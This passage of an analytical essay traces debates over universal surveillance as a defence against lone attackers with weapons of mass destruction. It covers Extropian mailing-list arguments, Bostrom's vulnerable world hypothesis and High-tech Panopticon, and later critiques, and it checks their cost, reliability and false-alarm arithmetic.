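| Cost at £50 per camera | £1,000 trillion | £1 trillion | £3.8 trillion |

The £50 price for a poor-quality webcam comes from Mike Steven, who was arguing against Lorrey. Lorrey believed the system would cost several times the world's output every year. On the corrected figures, the cameras alone would have cost about 5% of one year's output in 2000, or 18% with the narrower view. That is still very expensive, and it leaves out power, repairs, data links and wages, but it is far below Lorrey's estimate. The corrections also reduce his estimate of the network from 150,000 times the size of the existing internet to about 150 times,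 or nearly 600 with the narrower view.

Nobody in the exchange caught the errors. Steven objected that most of the cameras would be watching empty land, and that a system could follow nearly everyone with far fewer, especially if some of the cameras moved. Lorrey replied that walls would increase the number, since his apartment of less than 100 square meters would need five. Even at five cameras per home, 1.5 billion homes would need only 7.5 billion. Bostrom's later scheme could cost much less because it follows people instead of covering all the land.

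Steven's answer works well for ordinary crimes such as burglary, which rarely happen in an empty forest. It is less convincing for a weapon that could kill everyone, because its maker could go to the forest to avoid cameras. Steven accepted that no system could watch everybody from every angle all the time, but he thought the loss of privacy might be worthwhile if it kept "some religious nut" from destroying humanity before he could leave for an asteroid.

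Lorrey called this hypocritical, writing that Steven expected technology to improve people yet imagined future criminals as the worst people possible. Steven answered that technology might only make people more capable. He did not want a government to edit anyone's brain to make them nicer, so some people would still turn to crime, and each could do more damage. This is a good reply, because Steven's argument holds even if most people improve, as long as a few stay dangerous.

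Steven's own example shows that the system was poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe. A man in disguise poisons Steven's food. After Steven dies, a computer traces the man back through camera footage until it finds him putting on the disguise. Steven admitted that this was "a bit late for me personally" but thought that near-certain punishment would deter most poisoners. It would do little to deter the maniacs Sandberg had in mind.

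### Who looks at the pictures?

Even a cheap network of cameras is useless if nobody notices what it shows. Zero Powers had written that detecting a murder took little computing, because he could see it on his screen and call the police. Fabulich (2000), in *Surveilance was*, asked how Powers would know which screen to look at.

The numbers support Fabulich. If one guard could watch 100 screens, 20 billion cameras would need 200 million guards at a time, or 600 million over three shifts. Software could greatly reduce the number of guards by ignoring pictures in which nothing changes, as Steven suggested. But if each camera raised just one false alarm a year, people would still have to deal with about 55 million a day.

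Zero Powers compared the cameras to the web, where a search engine finds one page among millions. If he wanted to know what Fabulich had done that day, he would ask for the recording. He also wanted software to alert him if an enemy on his list bought a weapon, came near his house or spoke his name. Both ideas depend on knowing whom to watch. Someone trying to stop an unknown bomb maker needs a program that can recognize suspicious work by a stranger.

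Fabulich said that no existing computer could detect the events on Zero Powers's list unless a person had first analyzed the pictures. That was true in 2000, but software can now do much of this work. His other objection, about who would control the software, is less dated. He expected analysis to be scarce and expensive, so the government and the rich would get more of it than anyone else. The public might have access to every picture but not know which ones to look at.

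Zero Powers replied that governments did not own the search engines, and that a board of officials and civilians could oversee any central system. Fabulich answered that a computer searching on behalf of one person would do so about half as well if it also had to serve a second, so its owner would have a reason to keep others out. This is true of a machine at full capacity, but capacity can grow, and search engines now serve billions of people. However, a handful of companies run nearly all web searches, and a government could pressure them, as Fabulich feared it would pressure the centers that analyzed the pictures.

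Fabulich also disputed Zero Powers's claim that it would not matter who ran the system if its workings were open. He wrote that people also need to be able to recognize wrongdoing and act on it. Schneiker's insurers would at least have paid experts to recognize it, although the public would then have to trust those experts.

### Ubiquitous law enforcement

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the phrase "ubiquitous law enforcement" for a future in which monitoring and control are part of ordinary information technology. Nobody would need to watch a screen, because machines would report on their own users. Mike Wiik brought up Vinge's talk on the subject in the thread on 2 April 2000 and said Vinge had given it at the Conference on Computers, Freedom and Privacy in 1998, but Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, dated it to 1996.

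Some Extropians already knew the idea from elsewhere. In *Stay Away*, 'gene (1999) forwarded a news report about a November 1998 Cato Institute conference where Vinge and Brin spoke. Vinge warned that government might seem less intrusive while owning a piece of every processor and collecting taxes through people's own computers. A month after that message, in *Smart dust (How does Vinge do it?)*, Yudkowsky (1999) passed on a report about researchers in Berkeley who were developing sensors that could communicate with one another. The sensors, then five millimeters long, reminded him of devices in Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky*. He hoped Vinge was less accurate about "ubiquitous you-know-what", and thought that even talking about it had been a bad idea.

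Wiik combined Vinge's idea with others to show how such a system might grow:

1. To stop attackers from taking over innocent people's computers, the government requires a special chip in any computer that connects to the internet. People may refuse the chip, but then they cannot get online.
2. Hackers discover that the chips also report which sites people visit and whether their software is licensed. The government passes this information to favored companies.
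3. The government tries to stop people from tampering with the chips, on the scale of the war on drugs. Eventually every device becomes an informer.
4. People begin linking their brains through tiny machines, and the government requires police machines in the brain of anyone who wants to join.

The last step, in which smoke comes out of people's ears as the machines fight, is satire, but the earlier steps describe a plausible danger. A government can make monitoring nearly compulsory by tying it to something people need, and a system that starts with a narrow purpose can acquire others. A program to find homemade plagues could later report unlicensed films, because adding one more offense would take little extra work.

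In *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview published by Reason in 2007, Vinge said that pressure for surveillance would come from a strong government interest, but also from writers' unions, Hollywood and temperance groups that wanted technology to make people behave. He also accepted the premise behind Schneiker's argument. He said that terrorism would eventually threaten everyone's existence, and that in the extreme case anyone "having a bad hair day" could devastate continents.

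Vinge did not recommend universal monitoring as the answer. He also thought nuclear war between states was the most likely threat to human existence, and that people frightened of nuclear terrorism were neglecting it. Watching every citizen would do nothing about this danger if the governments doing the watching kept their missiles. In notes for a later talk, Vinge (2010) put some hope in huge numbers of well-meaning people cooperating online, citing Wikipedia, which had survived vandals better than he would once have expected. But volunteers cannot restore a damaged city in seconds, as they can an encyclopedia page.

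### After September 2001

Both sides of the thread could cite the September 11 attacks as evidence. Zero Powers guessed that the attacks would speed up the transparent society he had called for, "for good or ill". Surveillance did expand quickly. In October 2001 Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave investigators wider powers to collect records but gave citizens no matching power to watch the investigators.

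On 17 September Wiik wrote that the Extropians might never see many of their central values realized and should perhaps look for ways to limit the damage to liberty. He suggested using the alertness that many Americans now felt. A neighbor might know that Jim smoked marijuana and still consider him a good and responsible man, while an automatic sensor would detect the drug and trigger preparations for a police raid.

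People who know a suspect can sometimes notice things that a machine would miss. Joy recounted how police caught Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Newspapers published his manifesto under duress, and his brother recognized the writing. This supports Wiik's belief in local knowledge, but the brother's tip came after the deaths. Wiik's neighbor would also have to like Jim, and many people came under suspicion after the attacks because their neighbors disliked them.

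### Leitl's alternative

In December 2002 the list returned to the general argument. Spike Jones, who had joked in 2000 about cameras small enough for a wasp to carry, wrote that every society would have a "3 sigma element" of people who dreamed of killing as many others as possible. Because technology allowed each of them to do more and more damage, he had been convinced from 1995 onward that universal surveillance would come whatever path the future took.

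In statistics, three sigma means three standard deviations from the average. On a normal curve, about one person in 740 is at least that far out on one side, which would have been more than eight million people in 2002. Jones was surely speaking loosely, since that many aspiring mass murderers would very likely have been noticed, but his argument requires only a few.

Eugen Leitl answered, "So what. As long as they can't do it, we're cool." He denied that surveillance followed from the danger. He thought few technologies were really destructive, and listed conventional and nuclear explosives, nerve agents and biological agents, setting aside for the time being machines that eat the biosphere. He considered blanket surveillance one of the worst ways to prevent casualties, especially when an automated device could deliver a tiny but deadly package.

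He proposed three protections, all of which work without knowing who the attacker is:

- **Decentralization.** People would live farther apart and meet through convincing telepresence, with headsets, motion capture and fast connections beyond the cities.
- **Detection of agents.** Sensors everywhere would look for dangerous substances and microbes, and warn people immediately.
- **Seals and shields.** These would range from gloves and masks to suits and tents, and finally to closed ecosystems that recycle their own air and food.

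Leitl's sensors would monitor the air instead of people, so they would reveal little about anyone's opinions or habits. He thus separated detecting an attack from monitoring the population, which Jones had treated as the same thing. Wiik's drug sensor shows that this separation depends on what the sensors detect and whether they alert the residents or the police.

Leitl thought that once people were spread out, the threats would fall "almost to zero". This is reasonable for a bomb, which kills fewer people where fewer live. For an infectious disease, reducing contact matters more than increasing distance. If each patient would normally infect three others and telepresence removed 70% of contacts, each would infect 0.9 on average and the outbreak would die out. The Covid pandemic provided a partial test in 2020, when millions of office workers stayed at home and met by video. Working from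 home slowed the disease but did not stop it, partly because nurses, farm workers and warehouse staff could not work remotely.

His other protections were further from ready. In 2003 the American government began putting air samplers in large cities through its BioWatch program, but technicians had to take the filters to a laboratory, and results took up to a day and a half. Closed ecosystems were even harder to achieve. Eight people who sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2 in Arizona in 1991 needed oxygen from outside before their two-year stay ended.

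Leitl's plan therefore suited most attacks better than the rare one that might kill everybody. But universal surveillance was no closer to working, and masks and sensors save lives even if only some people have them. A camera network with gaps protects much less against an attacker who looks for them.

### Recorded alibis

Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, discussed recorded alibis and terrorism in a 2006 essay. An archive of alibis would store a record of what each person did, which someone accused of a crime could use to prove that he had been elsewhere. Unlike surveillance by guards watching screens, it would not require anyone to look at most of the recordings.

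Opening their records would help innocent suspects, and it would help the police quickly rule people out after an attack. If a million people lived near the scene and 99% of them opened their records, the other 10,000 would look suspicious for refusing, even if they were hiding only an affair or membership in an unpopular church. Hanson had described the same pressure using the example of school grades, and it could soon make a legally voluntary archive almost compulsory.

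To prevent an attack, someone would have to examine the records before anyone was accused. An attacker who controlled access to his own archive would refuse. Letting the police search every archive for signs of preparation would turn the alibi system into one-way surveillance. A judge could require a warrant for each search, but investigators would then need to suspect someone already, and a lone attacker is dangerous largely because nobody suspects him.

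### Smart dust for everyone

The Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, wanted to watch directly for preparations for attacks. Van Nedervelde's *SecurityPreserver* described a program to warn of biological, nuclear and nanotechnological attacks before anyone could fully plan them. He accepted that perfect defenses would make such warnings unnecessary, but did not expect defenses to be perfect. The foundation also had defense programs, including NanoShield, which Freitas and Michael Vassar described.

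Van Nedervelde proposed using smart dust, the technology that had impressed Yudkowsky in 1999, once the sensors were as small as dust particles. Governments would watch citizens, and citizens would run several independent systems to watch governments, companies and each other. His slogan was "Everyone has Eyes & Ears Everywhere". States would also watch each other, which he thought would settle disputes like those over Iraqi and Iranian weapons. Ordinary people would keep only the privacy of their thoughts. He considered this an extremely large sacrifice and expected people to accept it only if the transparency was truly mutual.

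Dai and Fabulich had found a weakness in earlier plans, which was that citizens would have to ask the government for access. Citizens with their own dust would not have to ask, but they would have to pay for it. Van Nedervelde wrote of "quintillions of sensors". One quintillion (10^18) spread over the world's land would be about 6,700 per square meter. Even at a hundredth of a cent each, they would cost $100 trillion, about twice the world's output in 2006. A volunteer project could hardly match a government at that scale unless the dust copied itself, and self-copying machines were one of the dangers the dust was supposed to guard against.

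Van Nedervelde recognized that people would resist. They might filter the air in their buildings, destroy the dust or control computers directly with their minds. He thought such evasion would be fairly easy to detect and worried more that nobody would act on what was detected, leaving ordinary citizens completely exposed while a dictatorship continued its secret projects. But filtered air does not prove guilt, because chip factories and vaccine plants need it for their normal work, and vaccine plants are among the places inspectors would most want to check. Even a sensor on every surface would therefore not solve Joy's problem of telling forbidden work from legitimate work.

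Van Nedervelde supported his case with a passage from the novelist Robert J. Sawyer, who wondered whether astronomers find no sign of aliens because lone terrorists, working unmonitored in private laboratories, had destroyed their civilizations. The lack of signs has many other possible explanations, so it is poor evidence for this one. The passage does show why Van Nedervelde wanted laboratories monitored, but if everyone could watch them, a terrorist could observe a virologist at work and learn techniques he could never have developed alone. Joy feared knowledge-enabled mass destruction, and a fully open laboratory would spread the knowledge. Closing the most dangerous rooms to the public would prevent this, but citizens would then have to trust the few people still allowed to look inside.

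## Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis and state monitoring

Van Nedervelde wanted citizens to do much of the watching themselves. Nick Bostrom described a system run by states.

Bostrom had worried about the danger since the 1990s. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, written while he was at the London School of Economics, Bostrom (1997) discussed why astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations. One possibility was that civilizations destroy themselves soon after developing advanced nanotechnology. He doubted that any major nation would deliberately kill everyone, but listed terrorism, Cold War-style standoffs and "empowered mad individuals" as risks. He did not suggest surveillance as a remedy. He thanked Dai, Finney, Hanson, Sandberg and Sullivan for discussions, and cited Brin only for a 1983 paper on extraterrestrial life.

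The essay is dated 9 April 1997, but Bostrom revised it that October and again in September 1998. He may therefore have written the phrase before Sandberg described the problem of destruction in July 1998, or added it two months later.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom circulated a much fuller argument, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, in November 2018 and published it in the journal *Global Policy* a year later. The paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back after drawing it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributed to luck.

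His main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Bostrom asked what would have happened if a bomb had needed no scarce materials, and anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He called this scenario "easy nukes" and worked through it roughly as follows:

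1. Szilard wants other physicists to stop publishing. He cannot persuade many of them without explaining why, and each explanation spreads the secret.
2. He convinces the American government, which bans nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. The physicists who lose their jobs wonder what the danger is, and some of them work it out. Scientists abroad discover it independently.
3. After several cities explode, governments confiscate glass and batteries, but pieces of glass remain everywhere.
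4. To enforce the ban, the authorities use paid informers, frequent raids on homes and constant digital monitoring. They may execute offenders on the spot.

Bostrom called this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, society breaks down until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns whenever civilization begins to recover.

Even in the optimistic version of Bostrom's example, brutal surveillance follows after many people have died. This makes the example persuasive, because the only choice left seems to be whether to start surveillance before or after the first explosions. But Bostrom had to invent the physics, so the example shows what such a technology might do to a society without providing evidence that one exists.

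### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization moves far enough out of what Bostrom called the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
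- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual, who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defined devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He set the threshold well below extinction because he thought even people suspicious of government would accept much more surveillance to prevent disasters of this size.

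Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability, the one closest to Sandberg's concern, arises when a technology lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. It depends on both how easy the weapon is to make and how much damage it does. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but Bostrom expected civilization to fall within a few years if the same team could instead make a germ that kills billions.

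Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belonged to an apocalyptic residual that nobody could deter, though he cited no evidence for the figure. If one person in a million attacked, they could reach the 15% threshold by killing an average of 150,000 people each, slightly more than the higher estimates of the deaths at Hiroshima in 1945. This average is the same whatever the size of the population.

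Bostrom also described vulnerabilities that do not involve lone destroyers, such as a weapon that rewards whichever state strikes first. He thought these needed stronger global governance. Stopping individual attackers may require it too, because they could make the germ in any country that refused to monitor its people. Bostrom compared such a country, even one that refused because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

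### The remedies he found insufficient

Sandberg had considered a similar list of remedies in 1998 without choosing one. Bostrom ruled out most of them as general solutions, though he thought several were useful.

Bostrom thought that stopping technological progress everywhere would itself be a catastrophe. He favored avoiding particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, and speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. These measures might delay a catastrophe, but they would not help for long if destruction stayed easier than defense.

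Bostrom suggested that changing people's motives enough to halve the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from individual attackers by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require. The number might be one or many thousands. Halving the number of potential attackers lowers it by about 0.3 of a tenfold step (log₁₀ 2). If the required number is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, the chance of disaster falls by about 10 percentage points when the uncertainty covers three steps, and by about 5 when it covers six. If one attacker is enough, the residual has to shrink to zero to prevent disaster.

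Censorship fails because other people can rediscover the secret. Controlling materials works for plutonium but not for something as common as glass. More careful risk assessment helps only if it leads to some other measure. The remaining options are deterrence, which Bostrom rejects for this purpose, and a system that would find attackers in time to stop them.

### Deterrence and interception

The threat of punishment deters a crime when the penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught, outweighs the gain. More cameras raise that chance, but even certain capture will not stop someone who wants to destroy a city more than he wants to live. Bostrom therefore wrote that deterrence would be inadequate "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught".

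Bostrom thought accountability could work against some threats. In his example of a much worse form of global warming, dangerous emissions build up slowly, so governments can punish polluters afterwards, and it does little harm if a few escape punishment. Punishment comes too late against a weapon that kills billions in one use.

Accountability would also stop some of the people on Bostrom's list of possible attackers, which includes extortionists and people who just want to see what would happen. Brin's open city might deter an extortionist, who wants to live to spend the money, but stopping the remaining attackers would still require preventive policing.

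### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what intensive preventive policing might look like, Bostrom described a system he called the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where an unseen guard could watch any inmate. It would work like this:

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. People may take it off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.
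2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted sound and video. Software interprets the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other clues in real time.
3. If the software finds something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. Someone who ignores repeated warnings may be arrested.
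5. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other software and human supervisors monitor the officers to prevent abuse.

Bostrom wrote in a note that he chose the tag's Orwellian name on purpose, as a reminder of how people might use such a system. Supervisors watch the officers, but the people wearing the tags cannot watch them, so the surveillance is one-way. Bostrom did not say who would appoint the supervisors or whether the public would see their findings.

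The same notes contain a version that gives citizens a larger role. The suspicious feed goes anonymously to 100 randomly chosen people instead of to an officer, and the authorities receive it if at least ten vote for an investigation. This would work well if ordinary people could recognize what they saw. If each had an independent 20% chance of recognizing a weapon in the making, at least ten would do so 99.8% of the time. If each had only a 5% chance, the vote would succeed less than 3% of the time. Their chance of recognizing a germ laboratory would probably be closer to 5%.

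The system would make encryption largely irrelevant to the police. Bostrom noted that encryption and anonymity tools made the future of online surveillance harder to predict than the future of physical surveillance. But he wrote that the authorities would have "no need" to crack ciphers, because they could see everything people typed and everything on their screens. Friedman had described this weakness of encryption in 2002, using the example of a mosquito-sized camera watching a keyboard. That camera would have to be sneaked into the house, whereas people would have to carry Bostrom's tag in themselves. The tag would still miss whatever a computer did while nobody was looking at it.

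### What it would cost

Bostrom wrote that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP. For 7.7 billion people, roughly the population in 2019, $140 each comes to $1.08 trillion. He did not say which measure of GDP he had in mind, and the claim depends on it:

| Measure of world GDP in 2019 | Approximate total | Cost of the system |
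|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates | $88 trillion | 1.2% |
| Purchasing power parity | $135 trillion | 0.8% |

The cost was under 1% of world GDP only when GDP was measured at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. That adjustment is reasonable for the officers' wages, but less so for chips and servers, which cost about the same everywhere. By 2025, growth and inflation had raised world GDP at market exchange rates to about $117 trillion, so $140 for each of 8.2 billion people was just under 1% of that too.

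The $140 figure is an assumption. At one megabit per second, a modest rate for video, each tag would upload about 3.9 terabytes a year. At $140 a year, that leaves 3.6 cents per gigabyte to pay for the tag, the data connection, the analysis, the officers and the police. Processing most of the video on the tag would reduce the cost, but the wearer could tamper with that processing.

Bostrom expected the system to pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. But his argument supports only the power to stop acts that almost everyone strongly opposes. If the money comes from using the tags against shoplifters and drug users, the government will have a financial reason to use them well beyond that limit.

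### How reliable it would have to be

Bostrom called for "extremely high reliability" without giving a number. Suppose one in a million of the world's 8 billion people, or 8,000, each try once to release a germ that could kill everyone. If the system stops a share s of these attempts, the expected number of successes is 8,000 × (1 − s). To keep that below 0.01, s must be above 99.999875%.

| Share of attempts stopped | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
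|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | nearly 100% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 99.9999% | 0.008 | 0.8% |

If another 8,000 people tried every year, even the last row would mean a 55% chance of disaster within a century.

Monitoring would not need to be as reliable against weapons that destroy only one city. If each bomb killed a million people, it would take 1,200 successful attacks to kill 15% of the population, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, so stopping a little over 85% of attempts would prevent it. The world would still lose more than a thousand cities, but there would be time to improve the system. If a weapon could kill everyone, a single successful attack would leave no chance to do so.

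The table's final column assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. In practice, one person who discovered how to fool the software could tell the others, and a power cut would disable many tags at once. Telephone companies have traditionally aimed to keep their exchanges working 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. The Panopticon could be down for no more than about 40 seconds a year, and even that assumes attackers could not choose when to act.

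Bostrom accepted that the success of monitoring would depend on how long the weapon took to prepare, how visible the work was and whether it looked different from permitted activities. He thought a state making full use of existing technology could handle a considerable share of possible cases. That is plausible for a weapon that takes weeks of unusual laboratory work, but much less so for his own example of the easy bomb, because people handle glass, metal and batteries every day and an officer might have only seconds to act before someone switched on the current.

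### What Bostrom concluded

Newspapers often reported the paper as a call for mass surveillance. In April 2019, after Bostrom spoke at the TED conference in Vancouver, the Oxford student newspaper *Cherwell* ran the headline "Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor". Bostrom told *Cherwell* that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said it observed that a general ability to survive black balls would require extremely effective preventive policing, supported by mass surveillance, and better ways of solving the worst global coordination problems.

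In the paper, Bostrom wrote that his argument gave a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen these capacities, meaning a reason that other considerations may outweigh. He said he had not settled whether they were desirable overall. He wrote that the strength of the reason was roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis was true. He treated the hypothesis as an open question, though he thought it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it was false.

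This claim is weaker than the one his critics often attributed to him, but anyone who accepts it should view surveillance more favorably. Bostrom also argued against waiting for a clear threat, because the surveillance system would take many years to build, while the warning might come only days or hours before an attack. He suggested that governments could build the system in advance and leave most of its powers unused, although people would in effect have to accept it before anyone knew whether they needed it.

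The paper deliberately presents one-sided evidence. Bostrom said he would write "almost nothing" about the disadvantages of surveillance and world government because readers already knew them, although he listed several near the end. Readers have to supply much of the other side themselves to reach an overall judgment.

### Brin's absence from the paper

Bostrom did not mention Brin or *The Transparent Society* in the text, notes or references. He also did not cite Halperin, Joy or Sandberg's 1998 messages. He thanked Sandberg for comments and cited three works Sandberg co-wrote, all on other subjects.

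Bostrom did not discuss mutual transparency either. The random panels of 100 citizens come closest, but their members look at a suspect and never at the authorities. He used the phrase "total social transparency" for a society that drifts into full surveillance because each step is convenient, but he did not say that citizens could see their rulers. He also mentioned "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before the system operates and each official sees only what he needs. This limits the watchers by dividing their power, whereas Brin wanted to expose them to public view.

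"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" mentions the cypherpunks once, in the subtitle of a book by the journalist Andy Greenberg. Bostrom cited the book in a note to show how hard it had become to keep scientific secrets. In another note, he gave the government's failed attempts to suppress strong encryption as an example of how hard it is to control scientific information.

### Are there enough people who want to destroy the world?

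Robin Hanson admired Bostrom's work but doubted that the danger was growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) wrote that many people in the technology world believed small groups were becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, computers and other tools, but he had yet to see anyone produce a data series showing this trend. He added a comment from Kevin Kelly, the *Wired* writer whom Brin had quoted in the 1990s, that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could have 200 or 2,000 years ago.

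Kelly's claim is hard to test. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot killed 149 other people by crashing an airliner. Nobody could have done that in 1815, but an arsonist could have burned down a crowded theater then.

Hanson also quoted more striking evidence from Sandberg, who had looked at an index of how many people different weapons could kill. The index rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons were no deadlier per dollar than an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had not found "any strong trend in small actor damage", although twenty years earlier he had warned the Extropians that technology would let each dangerous person do more and more harm.

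Bostrom could answer that a black ball is by definition a surprise. No one could have predicted the atomic bomb from a chart drawn in 1932. The lack of a trend therefore does not refute the hypothesis, but it removes one reason to believe it. Bostrom himself says the case for surveillance depends on how probable the hypothesis is.

The number of attackers matters for the same reason. If only one person in a billion would try to destroy the world, there would be eight attackers instead of 8,000, and the system could meet the same target by stopping about 99.9% of attempts. Few of the eight would have the necessary skill, and targeted policing might be enough to stop them.

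Hanson also warned against designing institutions around extreme cases, because it is very hard to weigh the unlikely disasters that more government would prevent against the unlikely ones it would cause.

### False alarms

If the software wrongly reported each wearer just once a year and correctly reported all 8,000 attackers, officers would receive a million false alarms for every real plot. At five minutes per alarm, about 360,000 officers could deal with them, which is affordable. But each officer would handle 22,000 alarms a year and see a real plot about once every 45 years, so it would be very difficult to stay attentive.

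Managers could test the officers with staged plots, as airports test screeners with fake images of weapons. Officers could also respond mildly to most alarms by using the tag to ask the wearer what he is doing before sending anyone. A chemist might tolerate one such call a year, but perhaps not one a day.

Mistakes become much more serious if the authorities imprison people on suspicion. Bostrom considered a policy of imprisoning anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. He thought that after several cities had been lost, the public would probably support jailing 100 innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. Keeping the number that low would require a remarkably accurate test, which wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000. If the test wrongly flagged 1%, 80 million innocent people would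 be imprisoned. Bostrom mentioned denying suspects access to dangerous equipment as a gentler alternative.

### Capture by tyrants

A government that can stop any illegal act can also stop any opposition by making it illegal. Bostrom acknowledged that the system could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He quoted Julian Sanchez, a writer on surveillance at the Cato Institute, who had warned in 2013 that even cameras used scrupulously for years would be hard to dismantle if the wrong people took power. Gilmore had given the cypherpunks much the same warning.

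Bostrom replied that refusing to build such a system might not prevent tyranny. A careful project begun in calm times, he argued, could prevent a worse one begun in a panic. He also hoped that cryptography and well-designed institutions could make the system hard to misuse, a problem the physicist Michael Nielsen later took up. He conceded in a note that even a system with good safeguards might inspire other governments to build systems without them.

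Suppose the hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, and the system would prevent half of the resulting disasters. It would then lower the risk of devastation by 5 percentage points. If permanent tyranny would be equally bad, the system is worth building only if it raises the risk of tyranny by less than 5 points. Nobody can estimate either change in risk well, but there are many twentieth-century examples of governments abusing secret police and none of a lone person devastating civilization.

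In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) wrote that existential risk researchers in general need to account for the dangers of exceptional measures taken to prevent catastrophes. They recommended more democratic control over the policies that come out of this research. Democratic approval would help with the first decision to build a monitoring system, but it would be less useful later if the system had made it dangerous to vote against the government.

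Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, also considered the costs and benefits of surveillance in the most favorable case, then relaxed the assumptions one at a time. She concluded that, as things stood, worldwide real-time surveillance was not a good idea.

Surveillance might also create attackers. The astronomer Ćirković argued in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024) that totalitarian rule drives some people into the apocalyptic residual. He named the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Mark had made a cruder version of this argument on the Extropians list in 1998.

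A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens, but the effect would not have to be large to matter. If surveillance doubles the number of attackers, it has to stop more than half of them to reduce the number of successful attacks. A nearly perfect system would do so easily, but a mediocre one, which a government would probably have for the first few years, might leave people both less free and less safe.

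### Protective technology

Better vaccines, masks and air filters could make some weapons much less deadly without surveillance. Bostrom agreed that a vulnerability ends once people can afford an adequate defense, and he recommended promoting disease monitoring and air filtration. But he argued against relying on such defenses because they might arrive too late, or might never exist for some weapons.

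This answer is correct but partly follows from Bostrom's definitions. If a cheap vaccine is already in use when someone invents a deadly germ, the germ is not a black ball. Surveillance looks necessary once he has assumed a weapon that ordinary defenses cannot stop and that people can make without scarce materials. People disagree about how many real technologies will fit that description. But surveillance might work against a weapon nobody has thought of yet, while a vaccine works only against particular germs.

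Ćirković suggested looking into Bostrom's urn of inventions before drawing from it. He wanted researchers to map possible technologies and how they connect, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that governments could steer away from dangerous branches. He compared this to the way a mechanic can repair a car without replacing every part because he knows how the parts fit together. But a mechanic works on a machine that somebody has already designed. A map of undiscovered weapons would also be very useful to an attacker, and Bostrom had warned in a note that assessing risks can spread dangerous information.

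Bostrom described several measures for biology that are much narrower than the Panopticon. Governments could run background checks on people who work in certain laboratories, track key equipment, and require suppliers to know their customers. They could also restrict DNA synthesis machines to a few closely monitored companies, which would fill orders for everyone else. Inspectors would then need to watch only those companies and their customers. The plan works only as long as making the weapon requires something that a few companies can control.

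## Monitoring designed to limit the watchers

Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would let officials look into everyone's life, with supervisors to keep the officials honest. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) asked whether someone could design a system that stopped catastrophic acts and left people at least as free as they are now. He called such a system "provably beneficial surveillance".

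### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen used "provable" to mean mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He did not offer a design. He noted that most surveillance programs have little outside oversight, rarely divide the work among parties with different motives, and often face no effective competition. He found this encouraging because it meant hardly anyone had tried the obvious improvements.

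He was also surprised at how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seemed to have done. He wrote that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about the typical citizen. As a partial explanation, he noted that Apple has no power of life and death over him. The watchers' power over people may therefore matter as much as how much they can see.

Competition is the hardest of Nielsen's three improvements to apply. He thought surveillance was more naturally a monopoly than computing. Also, if people could choose who watched them, a bomb maker would choose the laxest watcher. Competition would work better among auditors, because several rival groups could search one system for abuses, and one honest group would be enough to find them.

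A proof can show that a program passes on only the pictures it is supposed to, but not that nobody has installed a second camera. Brin raised much the same objection to privacy laws in 1998. Nielsen cited Brin's book and Schneier's criticism of it in a footnote.

### Getting an answer without the data

Some of the tools for such a system already existed. In a 2018 talk in San Francisco, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, compared two ways of searching a bag for a bomb. A police officer who opens the bag sees everything in it, while a bomb-sniffing dog reveals only whether there is a bomb. The owner can also see that the officer used a dog and hear whether it barked.

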